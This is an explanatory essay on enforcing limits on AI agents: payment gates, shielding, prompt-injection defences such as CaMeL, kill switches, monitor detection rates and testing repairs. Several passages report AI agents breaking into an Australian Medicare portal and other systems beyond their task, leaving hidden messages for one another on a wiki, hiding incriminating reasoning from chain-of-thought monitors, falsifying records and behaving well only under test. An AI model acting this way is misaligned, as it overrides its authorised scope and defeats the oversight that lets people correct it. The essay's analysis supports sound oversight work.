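Sometimes the shop can move the gate to a later step. If the agent writes a script that one of the shop's own computers runs, a gate on that computer can check the script's actions as they happen. Amer and colleagues note that enforcement can then be exact again, provided that the harm lies in those actions and the gate covers them. When a supplier's sales clerk reads the agent's message, the shop has no such gate. It can instead restrict the agent to a dozen fixed messages with blanks for the invoice number and date. A program can check those exactly, but the agent can no longer answer an unexpected question.

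### Controllers that take over in time

A payment gate can always block a transfer at the last moment. For a moving machine, a crash may already be unavoidable by then, so any limit on its actions has to take effect earlier.

Engineers can enforce such limits with the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects which one controls the system. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated new flight-control software and a backup based on the simpler control laws of the 747.

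Suppose a neural network is driving a warehouse robot towards a wall at 2 metres per second. The simple controller only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared, and the switch chooses between them ten times a second. The robot can accelerate by at most 1 metre per second squared. In the next tenth of a second, it can therefore travel at most 0.205 metres and reach at most 2.1 metres per second, and from that speed it needs

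2.1² / (2 × 2) = 1.10 metres

to stop. The switch leaves the network in charge while the wall is at least 1.31 metres away, and otherwise it brakes. After every step, the robot either still has room to stop or is already stopping, so it never hits the wall. The proof covers the brakes, the maximum acceleration and the switch, and it allows the network to do anything at all.

Caution makes the robot less useful. If the engineers allow for worn brakes by assuming half the braking power, the switch has to brake at 2.41 metres, and the robot slows down more often for walls it would not have hit.

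Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, where a system may try dangerous actions while it has still learned very little. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) place a program called a shield between the learner and its environment. The shield needs a simple model of how the environment can respond to each action, but it doesn't need a model of how the learner works.

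To build a shield, a program lists all the situations that break no safety rule. It removes any situation where no action is certain to lead to a situation still on the list, and repeats this until no more need to be removed. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to a situation on the list. For example, suppose a tank overflows above 100 litres, and its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but up to 6 litres may flow in before the valve can close, which would make the tank overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres.

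A shield works during and after training, but only as far as its model of the environment is right. If the valve really lets in 3 litres a second, the tank can still overflow. The list of situations also grows quickly. Ten quantities with 100 possible values each make 100 billion billion combinations, so a shield usually needs a much simplified model. A system trained behind a shield may never have learned to avoid the danger itself, so the guarantee ends if someone removes the shield.

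### Permissions for software agents

Operators mostly limit software agents through permissions, following a principle from the 1970s called least privilege, which is to give each program only the access its job requires. The payment agent might have permission to read the invoice mailbox and pay the shop's 40 existing suppliers, but not to add a supplier or change an account number.

This differs from instructing the agent not to pay strangers. The model reads that instruction as text and will probably follow it, but a cleverly worded invoice may persuade it not to. If the bank holds the list of suppliers, it rejects a payment to anyone else, such as a thief whose account number is on a forged invoice, no matter what the model has read. A forged invoice in a real supplier's name can still cause an overpayment, but that money goes to a company the shop knows and can ask for a refund.

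An attacker can still misuse the permissions the agent does have. Instructions hidden in an invoice might lead the agent to pay a real supplier twice or email the shop's price list to a competitor. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in material it was only supposed to process. Amer and colleagues cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which distinguishes prompt injection from older injection attacks, where the software can enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

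*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system meant to enforce limits from outside the model. One language model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program, such as "find this supplier's latest invoice, read the amount, pay it". A second model reads the invoice and extracts the amount, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every action. Because the first model never sees the invoice, text in the invoice can't add a step to the program, though it can still supply a false amount.

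An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, email and workplace chat, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. The protected agent thus completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. That seems a small loss for an agent with access to a bank account, but the difference is only about seven tasks, and a shop might lose more or less on its own work.

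CaMeL's security is only as good as its policies, which somebody has to write. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that hidden text can still distort a summary the user reads. The harm is again in the meaning of the text, and the system takes no forbidden action.

### Seeing and stopping every action

All these designs assume that nothing gets around them. Suppose the shop's bank also accepts files containing many payments. If the gate treats "upload file" as one action without reading the contents, the agent can send 200 transfers of any size. Or an employee fixing an urgent problem might give the agent the password to the shop's online banking. The promise would then be false even though the gate still worked as designed.

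The shop can look for such gaps by comparing the bank statement with the gate's records. A payment that appears only on the statement proves that another route exists. If the two match, there may still be a route that nobody has used yet, so someone also needs to list every password and key that can move money. The agent must also be unable to change the gate, which is easy to overlook if it helps maintain the shop's software.

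*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents had recently broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents don't contradict the theorem about exact gates, which assumes that the gate covers every action. But they are a strong reason to ask for evidence that it does, especially if an agent can write and run its own programs. Similarly, Amer and colleagues write that earlier research on programs that leak information through unexpected channels gives reasons to examine each barrier but doesn't establish that every barrier must fail.

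The gate must also be able to block a payment before the money moves. A program that reads the bank statement and raises an alarm is useful for monitoring, but it cannot guarantee that a transfer will never happen. The guarantee also depends on what happens if the gate crashes. It holds if payments stop until someone repairs the gate. Some operators prefer to let every payment through so that business can continue, and their guarantee lasts only until the first crash.

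### Listing the right actions

A gate enforces its list of rules as written, including any mistakes. For example, if the shop's list forbids the agent to delete invoice records but not to overwrite them, the agent can still replace one with a blank page.

The shop can instead list what the agent may do and block everything else. The theorem still applies, since a program can look up an action in either kind of list. If the staff forget to forbid a harmful action, the gate lets it through, whereas if they forget to permit a useful one, the agent gets stuck and someone has to help it. With 12 of the 600 invoices a month coming from new suppliers, the staff would have 12 extra cases to handle. A list of permitted actions is usually the better choice for an agent that does one well-defined job, but for a general assistant the list may have to be so long that it offers little protection.

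Whether an action is wrong can also depend on earlier ones. Paying a genuine supplier 800 dollars is a mistake if the same invoice has already been paid. The gate can block a second payment for the same invoice number, but it may miss the duplicate if the supplier writes "INV-204" on the invoice and "INV 204" on the reminder. The staff can fix this too, though they will probably discover the problem only after a double payment.

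### A safe state to fall back to

Stopping an action is useful only if it leaves things in an acceptable state. Stopping a single payment usually does, because the money stays in the account and the worst result is a late fee. This is one reason payments suit a gate well.

A series of payments is more complicated because the gate may stop it partway through. Suppose the agent pays an invoice for 3,000 dollars in three equal instalments, and the daily limit stops the third. The shop has then paid 2,000 dollars to a supplier who will not ship anything until the rest arrives. The total stayed within the limit, but it would have been better to check the whole plan before the first instalment. The same problem arises when an agent moves customer records to a new system and the gate stops it after it has deleted the old copy but before it has finished the new one.

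For some machines, stopping is dangerous. The warehouse robot can simply brake, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. For these machines, the Simplex design needs a backup that can carry on the task, and engineers have to verify that backup for every situation in which it might take over. This can be much harder than verifying a program that only brakes.

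Many operators use human review as a backup. If the payment gate passes 200 cases a day to a clerk who has time to read 50, the clerk will probably approve most of the rest unread. The shop should account for this review work by either hiring more clerks or accepting that most of those payments will wait.

### Switching off a model that someone else hosts

The most drastic limit is to switch off the whole model, and politicians have asked for a way to do this. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI told two members of the US Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". A bill then before the House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk.

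An order only helps if the company can carry it out. On 13 October 2026, the Commons committee questioned Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI and Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, listed in UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) as their companies' heads of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Lord Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if a British security agency or the government's AI Security Institute produced convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI could pause the training or release of a model it controlled. But both said their power to switch a model off depends on who hosts it, because models can also run on other companies' computers, which the developers do not fully control.

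These were statements about what the companies would do, not demonstrations. Still, a company has little reason to understate its control over its own products, so the admission is probably more reliable than the promises. It is also what we would expect from the theory of gates, because a switch at OpenAI stops only the copies that depend on OpenAI's systems, and any other copy is a route around it.

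The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls them difficult to control once released. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a new regulator with the power to suspend services whose risks nobody can control. This power could work well against a company that runs a model as a service, but it could do little about copies on thousands of private computers. For open-weight models, the decision that matters is therefore whether to publish the parameters.

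The shop has a simpler option. It can cancel the agent's access to the bank, which stops the payments without switching off the model. This works whether the model runs at OpenAI, on another company's computers or on a machine in the shop. Someone in the shop will then have to know how to pay the suppliers by hand.

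## Monitoring as a substitute for prevention

Cancelling the payment agent's access to the bank helps only if somebody notices that the agent has gone wrong. Monitoring means observing a system in use and raising an alarm, possibly after an action has taken effect. It may be the best the shop can do for rules that no gate can check exactly, such as rules about what the agent may write to a supplier.

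A supplier that promises monitoring accepts that failures will happen and commits to noticing them within a stated time and with a stated probability. For example, the supplier might promise to notice at least 99% of the agent's unauthorised orders within 24 hours, but this would not reduce the number of unauthorised orders the agent places.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose people use a system 100 million times, it fails once in 100,000 uses, and its monitor detects 99% of failures. The system then fails 1,000 times, and the monitor detects 990 of those failures and misses 10. The supplier can truthfully advertise a rate of one undetected failure per 10 million uses, but users still experience all 1,000 failures.

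The monitor also raises false alarms. If it flags 0.1% of the uses in which nothing went wrong, that adds about 100,000 alarms to the 990 real ones, so only about 1% of alarms are real. This seems odd for a monitor that is right about 99% of failures and 99.9% of everything else. The reason is that good uses outnumber failures by 100,000 to one. With a failure rate p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

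d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

Someone has to review the alarms, which at five minutes each would take about 8,400 hours, more than a year's work for four people. Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when 99 in 100 alarms are false. If they dismiss 5% of the real ones, they will miss about 50 failures, five times as many as the monitor missed. The operator can reduce the reviewing by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more failures.

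The detection rate is harder to measure than the false-alarm rate, because nobody has noticed the failures that the monitor missed. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged uses has only a 0.1% chance of including one of the 10 missed failures. Testers can instead plant failures and count how many the monitor flags. By the zero-failure bound, it has to catch 299 out of 299 to support a detection rate of 99% with 95% confidence. This test takes little work, but it covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

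### Whether the alarm comes in time

Late detection is good enough if people can still undo the harm. Suppose the payment agent pays an invoice twice, and the bank can recall a payment for 24 hours. If the monitor raises an alarm after one hour, the clerk has 23 hours to recall the payment. But if the monitor raises 100 alarms a day and the clerk can read only 50, the backlog grows by 50 a day. After ten days, a new alarm waits ten days to be read, even though the monitor still raises it within an hour. Detection and response together must take less time than the harm takes to become permanent.

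Some harm is immediately irreversible. If an agent emails a customer's medical details to the wrong person, a monitor that detects the mistake within a second is too late to prevent the disclosure. The monitor is still worth having because it can prevent a second email, but detecting 99% of such mistakes afterwards would not prevent any of the first emails.

Monitoring is therefore much better at dealing with faults that recur than with a fault that can ruin the shop in one step, which gives the monitor only one chance. Suppose the agent pays one supplier's bill twice every week, and a monitor has a 20% chance of noticing each time. The monitor has about an even chance of noticing within three weeks, and the chance that it misses 14 double payments in a row is about 4%. These figures assume that each double payment gives the monitor a fresh chance to notice, but a monitor that misreads the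 supplier's invoices may miss all 14.

External limits can also slow harm enough for monitoring to keep up. The shop's daily limit on payments does this if someone checks the account each morning.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics.

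Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes how an agent running this model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

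Neither the Australian government nor OpenAI noticed the breach at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then searched the records of billions of earlier runs for similar behaviour, and found the Australian breach only through that search.

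| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this in its records | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 89 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 98 |

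(The first two dates are American. In Australia it was already the next day.)

A faster monitor would have shortened only the first 54 of the 89 days before the portal went offline. OpenAI took another 30 days to email the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The email went to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

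Even an immediate alarm might not have stopped the agent from reading the files, but it would have let the agency close the hole almost three months earlier, before somebody with worse intentions could find it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". He was probably right, but that was because of what the portal contained. If it had held patient records, nobody could have made them private again in August or September.

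The first account of the damage was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. The late-September statement relayed by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that had relied on the email might not have changed its credentials.

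At the October hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. According to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, he said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. It sounds as if the time taken to detect a breach had fallen from 54 days to two.

An OpenAI agent obtained unpublished fire statistics from an Australian state's National Parks and Wildlife Service. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* reports that this breach, too, is thought to date from June. OpenAI learned of it on 29 September and notified the Australian authorities on 1 October. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that the discovery came out of OpenAI's wider investigation of past activity. Notice came 48 hours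 after discovery, a real improvement on the 30 days in the Medicare case. But if the June date is right, detection took at least 91 days, longer than for Medicare, and the case is no evidence that the real-time monitor works.

These cases give a rough measure of how well the search through old records worked. By mid-August, the search had found activity at four Australian government sites. The fifth turned up about six weeks later, although it dated from the same month. The search had therefore found at most 80% of the known cases by mid-August. With only five cases, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 28% to 99.5%, and this is probably too generous because the count leaves out any undiscovered cases.

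OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare breach and paged staff for an urgent review. It could test this by replaying the old run with the new monitor switched on. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a similar test on a model for long tasks. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously taken unintended actions, and said the new controls caught far more of them. That is encouraging, but it isn't a detection rate, and the set was too small to support a precise one. OpenAI also cut off live internet access in these research environments and gave the models stored copies of web pages. This may well be more reassuring than the monitoring, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

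Someone has to specify what counts as a failure before a monitor can raise an alarm. Marles described what the agents did at the other sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, as "entirely normal". Cybernews cites a later report by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that hundreds of agents had tried different tactics for almost a week to get at the Institute's data. OpenAI says that attempts to bypass the access controls there failed. A monitor that flagged only successful break-ins would have raised no alarm during that week, after which the agents moved on to Medicare.

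Anyone who promises to detect failures should also say who will be told about them. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI agents left messages for one another on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The outside researchers who uncovered the episode inferred that OpenAI had noticed and shut the agents down, apparently without disclosing it. If so, OpenAI detected the problem through monitoring but did not tell the wiki's owners. Australia now plans to require AI companies by law to report such incidents.

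### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no unauthorised access by its models to Australian government systems. KBC reports that Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, said it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts", records of what a model read, wrote and did.

How much this shows depends on how often the search misses a case that is there. If the search finds each case with probability d, and there are k cases, the probability of finding none is

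(1 − d)ᵏ.

We can reject any k for which this is below 5%, as with the bound for tests that all pass.

| Chance that the search finds a given case | Finding none rules out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1 or more cases |
| 90% | 2 or more |
| 50% | 5 or more |
| 10% | 29 or more |
| 1% | 299 or more |

The number of transcripts does not appear in the formula. A search of 300 million transcripts that finds only one case in ten could easily miss a dozen breaches. A careful person reading a thousand transcripts would settle the question if they were the right thousand. The number does matter when estimating the failure rate. If the 300 million transcripts are a random sample of use, finding no cases gives an upper limit of about 3/(d × 300 million), or one in 50 million when d is 50%.

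The formula also assumes that the search's chance of finding each case is independent of whether it finds the others. If Anthropic's models had broken into ten agencies by the same trick, and the search could not detect it, the search would have missed all ten. A detection rate of 90% might mean that the search finds every case of nine common types and none of a tenth type.

None of this is a reason to think that Anthropic overlooked anything. Its models have broken into other organisations' systems, and if the same search found those incidents, it can detect at least some break-ins. But at the hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. A lack of complaints from the owners of other systems is therefore weak evidence that a company's models have not broken into them, and the company has to rely almost entirely on its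 own search.

Anthropic could make its statement much more informative by testing the search. Its staff could hide 299 made-up transcripts of break-ins, some modelled on the Medicare case, among the real transcripts and publish how many the search found. They would also need to state which transcripts the search covered. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so it can't find anything earlier.

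### Monitors that are themselves learned

People cannot read hundreds of millions of transcripts. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its own models help review about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Information Age. At that scale the monitor almost has to be a learned system, so its detection rate has the same limits as any other test result for such a system.

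A learned monitor may also make the same mistakes as the system it monitors, particularly if the same developer built both. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 failures in the earlier example come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares, and that it catches only 10% of those and 99% of the rest. It then misses 180 of the 200 and 8 of the other 800, for a total of 188 missed failures instead of 10. The supplier may have honestly measured a 99% catch rate in a test, because the people who planted the test failures did not think of this misunderstanding.

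The obvious way to catch failures that one monitor misses is to add a second, and comparing the two can also provide an estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose the first monitor finds 900 failures, the second finds 800, and 720 of these are found by both. The first has then found 90% of the failures that the second found. If the two work independently, the first has probably found about 90% of all failures, so there are about 1,000 in total. Together the monitors have found 980, which leaves about 20 that both missed.

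But independence is the same assumption that failed when separate teams wrote 27 versions of one program. If there are another 200 failures that neither monitor can recognise, the two lists stay the same, so the calculation still gives 20 missed failures when the true number is 220. Shared errors always make the estimate too low, and so make the system look safer than it is, because the lists overlap more than they would if the monitors were independent.

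The second monitor should therefore work from different information. For the payment agent, the shop could use an ordinary program that compares the bank statement with the list of goods received. It would find a payment for kettles that never arrived, even if the invoice looked convincing to a language model. The shop has no comparable record for checking the agent's messages, although an unexpected delivery from a supplier would eventually provide similar evidence.

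### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many monitors for language models read the chain of thought as well as the actions. This can reveal a problem earlier, since a model may write out a plan to get round a block before trying it. It also helps with actions that look harmless. An agent that denies a refund because it has misread the policy sends the same message as one that denies it to save the shop money, and the difference may show only in the reasoning.

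OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought had become less useful as a source of evidence. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra's system card calls the overall decline "substantial", as The Stack reports. The decline was not entirely unexpected. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

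OpenAI responded partly by extending its monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The overview does not state what share of failures the monitoring detects. A monitor that reads everything can still miss a failure if the text no longer contains evidence of it.

The decline also makes it harder to compare the two models. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, but that count depends on the monitor as well as the model. If each model failed 20 times, a monitor that caught 90% of Sol's failures and 45% of Astra's would correctly flag Sol 18 times and Astra 9 times. To the extent that the monitor depended on the models' reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be due to worse detection. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at staying within its authorised scope, so at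 least part of the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone cannot show how much.

Actions remain visible even when the written reasoning reveals little. The commands the agent sent to the Medicare server would be just as suspicious without any explanation, provided someone was watching at the time. A supplier that replaces Sol with Astra should therefore plant the same failures in both and measure the monitor's detection rate again, once with the reasoning and once with the actions alone. The actions-only rate is safer to put in a contract because it doesn't depend on the next model continuing to write down its reasoning.

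## Whether a known failure has been fixed

When a monitor or a customer reveals a failure, the supplier usually changes the system and announces that it has fixed the problem. Suppose the shop's refund agent wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a kettle because she has opened the box. The supplier retrains the agent and says this won't happen again. The supplier might mean that the agent will never give the same answer to the same message, or that it will never wrongly refuse another opened item. The shop probably also assumes that the retraining has caused no new mistakes.

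### Three promises about recurrence

A supplier can easily guarantee that an agent won't repeat a failure when it receives exactly the same message. The supplier stores the message and adds a filter that sends a prepared reply whenever it arrives again. The filter only has to compare two texts, and the agent needs no retraining. But the next customer will describe the same problem in different words, and the filter won't match the message. This kind of guarantee is even less useful for a self-driving car, because its cameras will almost never produce the same images twice.

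Most people want a promise that no failure of the same kind will recur, so someone must define that kind. "Wrongly refuses an opened kettle", "wrongly refuses an opened item" and "misstates the returns policy" all describe the same incident, but they cover very different numbers of requests. If the kind is an action, such as a transfer above 1,000 dollars, an action gate can rule it out. If it depends on what a reply means, an exact filter is usually infeasible, and the supplier can then offer only a failure rate from tests.

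It is harder still to promise that retraining causes no new failures, because each parameter contributes to many outputs. An agent that has learned to accept opened kettles may start accepting opened food. The supplier can check for such changes by running the old and new versions on the same requests, but this again gives only a failure rate. A new rule at a gate is much easier to vouch for, because the only new mistake it can make is to block something it should have let through. The shop can estimate how often that would happen by running the rule over last year's payments.

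### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with an update made for another purpose. Its software had long included a feature that keeps the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses, and this feature had not caused the problem before. Waymo explains in its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), that a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

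Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, shortly after the release reached most of its cars. That day in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side, close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened already.

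Every school bus in Austin carries cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, they filmed 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet in stages from 5 to 17 November.

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district, assuring it that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had come after that letter (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). In one, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it "can guarantee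 its vehicles will comply with the law". Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

Those five violations don't show that the fix failed, because the five cars may still have been running the old software. The cameras had filmed all 19 violations by 14 November, three days before the last cars received the update. But the district had good reason to feel misled, because the letter described the update as a solution on the first day of its rollout.

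Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September. The district had recorded 19 violations, so at least seven either never led to a citation or had a cause other than the one Waymo had repaired. Any other cause would matter because the district wanted the cars to stop passing its buses altogether.

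The violations continued. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a Waymo slows but does not fully stop while an adult and a child cross in front of it to reach their bus. By the middle of January, the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

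The best-documented of these took place on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board, gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 in the morning, a Waymo with nobody inside approached a bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. It was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person the software can consult when it is uncertain: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed in all, and nobody crashed.

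The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the November fix would probably not have prevented this violation even if it worked perfectly, because the car had stopped and did not move until a person gave it a wrong answer. Sending doubtful cases to a human is a common way to repair a learned system, but the system can then also fail when the human makes a mistake.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents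 is confidential. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

Both statements can be true. The remedy had been in place for almost a year by then, while the faulty release had been in service for only about three months, so most incidents could have come after the remedy even if the rate had halved. But if the incidents stopped in March, most of them must have come in the first few months after the remedy, and it is hard to see how the November update made much difference. Waymo would have to credit its later changes. Incidents may also have continued after March without anyone issuing a citation. The dates that would settle this are available to NHTSA but not to the public.

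### What a clean run after a repair shows

Suppose a car used to pass one stopped bus in every 1,000 it met, and since a repair it has met 1,000 without passing any. If the repair had done nothing, the probability of such a clean run would be

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 = 37%.

So a clean run of this length is weak evidence that the repair worked. By the zero-failure bound, the run would have to last about 3,000 encounters for the probability of seeing no failures, if the repair had not worked, to fall below 5%. In general, a clean run has to be about three times as long as the average gap between failures was before the repair.

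Even that shows only that the failure rate has fallen, and the fall may be small. The table gives the probability of a clean run for one repair that does nothing and two that partly work.

| Encounters without a failure | Repair does nothing (1 in 1,000) | Repair halves the rate (1 in 2,000) | Repair cuts the rate tenfold (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
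| 3,000 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 6,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 55% |
| 30,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 5% |

After 3,000 encounters without a failure, the operator can reject the hypothesis that the failure rate is unchanged, but a repair that only halved that rate would produce the same result more than a fifth of the time.

In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo seven school buses and a car park for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. Even if each car had met a bus once a minute, there would have been only 480 encounters. Unrepaired cars that failed once in 1,000 encounters would have had a 62% chance of handling all 480 correctly. The session could therefore have shown very little about whether the fix worked, though Waymo has described it as collecting data on light patterns and may not have intended it as a test. School Transportation News reports that the district saw two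 or three more violations afterwards.

Real roads provide much more evidence. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief says the fleet encounters school buses thousands of times a week. If that means 3,000, one week would be enough to test a repair against an old failure rate of 1 in 1,000, provided that somebody checks every encounter. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

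A repair is easy to misjudge without the number of encounters. Austin's cameras filmed 19 violations in the 13 weeks up to 17 November and about five in the next eight weeks. Luck could plausibly explain the drop, because roughly three of those eight weeks would have been school holidays, when there are hardly any buses to pass. If the update had changed nothing, a split at least this favourable would have come up about 27% of the time with the holidays left out, compared with about 5% with them included.

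By the same reasoning, Waymo's clean record since March would be strong evidence of a real improvement. At the earlier rate of five violations in five school weeks, about 20 would be expected in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the recall query, and seeing none by chance would be practically impossible. The record would still be consistent with a violation about every seven school weeks, and it depends on Waymo's own statement, on the cameras, and on the authorities continuing to issue citations.

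The old failure rate is often uncertain as well, because a repair usually follows only a few failures. Suppose an agent fails once in its first month, the supplier repairs it, and the second month is clean. If nothing had changed, the one failure was equally likely to fall in either month, so the clean month is almost no evidence that the repair worked. The agent would need 19 clean months before the chance of its one failure falling in the first month dropped to 5%. With five failures in the first month, a single clean month is enough, because an unchanged agent would have all five in the first month only 3% of the time.

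These figures are still too favourable to the supplier, because people tend to order repairs after a run of bad luck. An agent that averages two failures a month will sometimes have five. If the supplier repairs it after a month like that, the next month will usually look better even if the repair did nothing. The shop can avoid this error by comparing the new version with the agent's record over the whole year.

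### Suppression and removal

A retrained system may pass thousands of new tests and still have the fault if the tests resemble the examples used in retraining. Retraining adjusts the parameters until the system gives the right outputs on those examples, and many different adjustments would achieve this. Some would change how the refund agent treats opened goods in general, while others would only change how it responds to the word "kettle". Retraining doesn't distinguish between them, because both reduce the error on the examples to zero.

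If a repair works only on inputs like the training examples, it has suppressed the behaviour without removing it. In 2026 experiments by Angell and colleagues, rewording a prompt raised Llama's chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A tester who had used only the original wording would have concluded that training had removed the behaviour. Angell and colleagues also made the model refuse less often by altering its activations, which suggests that training had suppressed its ability to give such answers but left most of that ability in place.

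Good behaviour may also depend on whether the model detects a test. By the time of its release, OpenAI's o3 had almost stopped falsifying records in tests, but this improvement may not hold elsewhere. A model that behaved well only when it detected signs of a test, and did not write this down, would have produced the same result.

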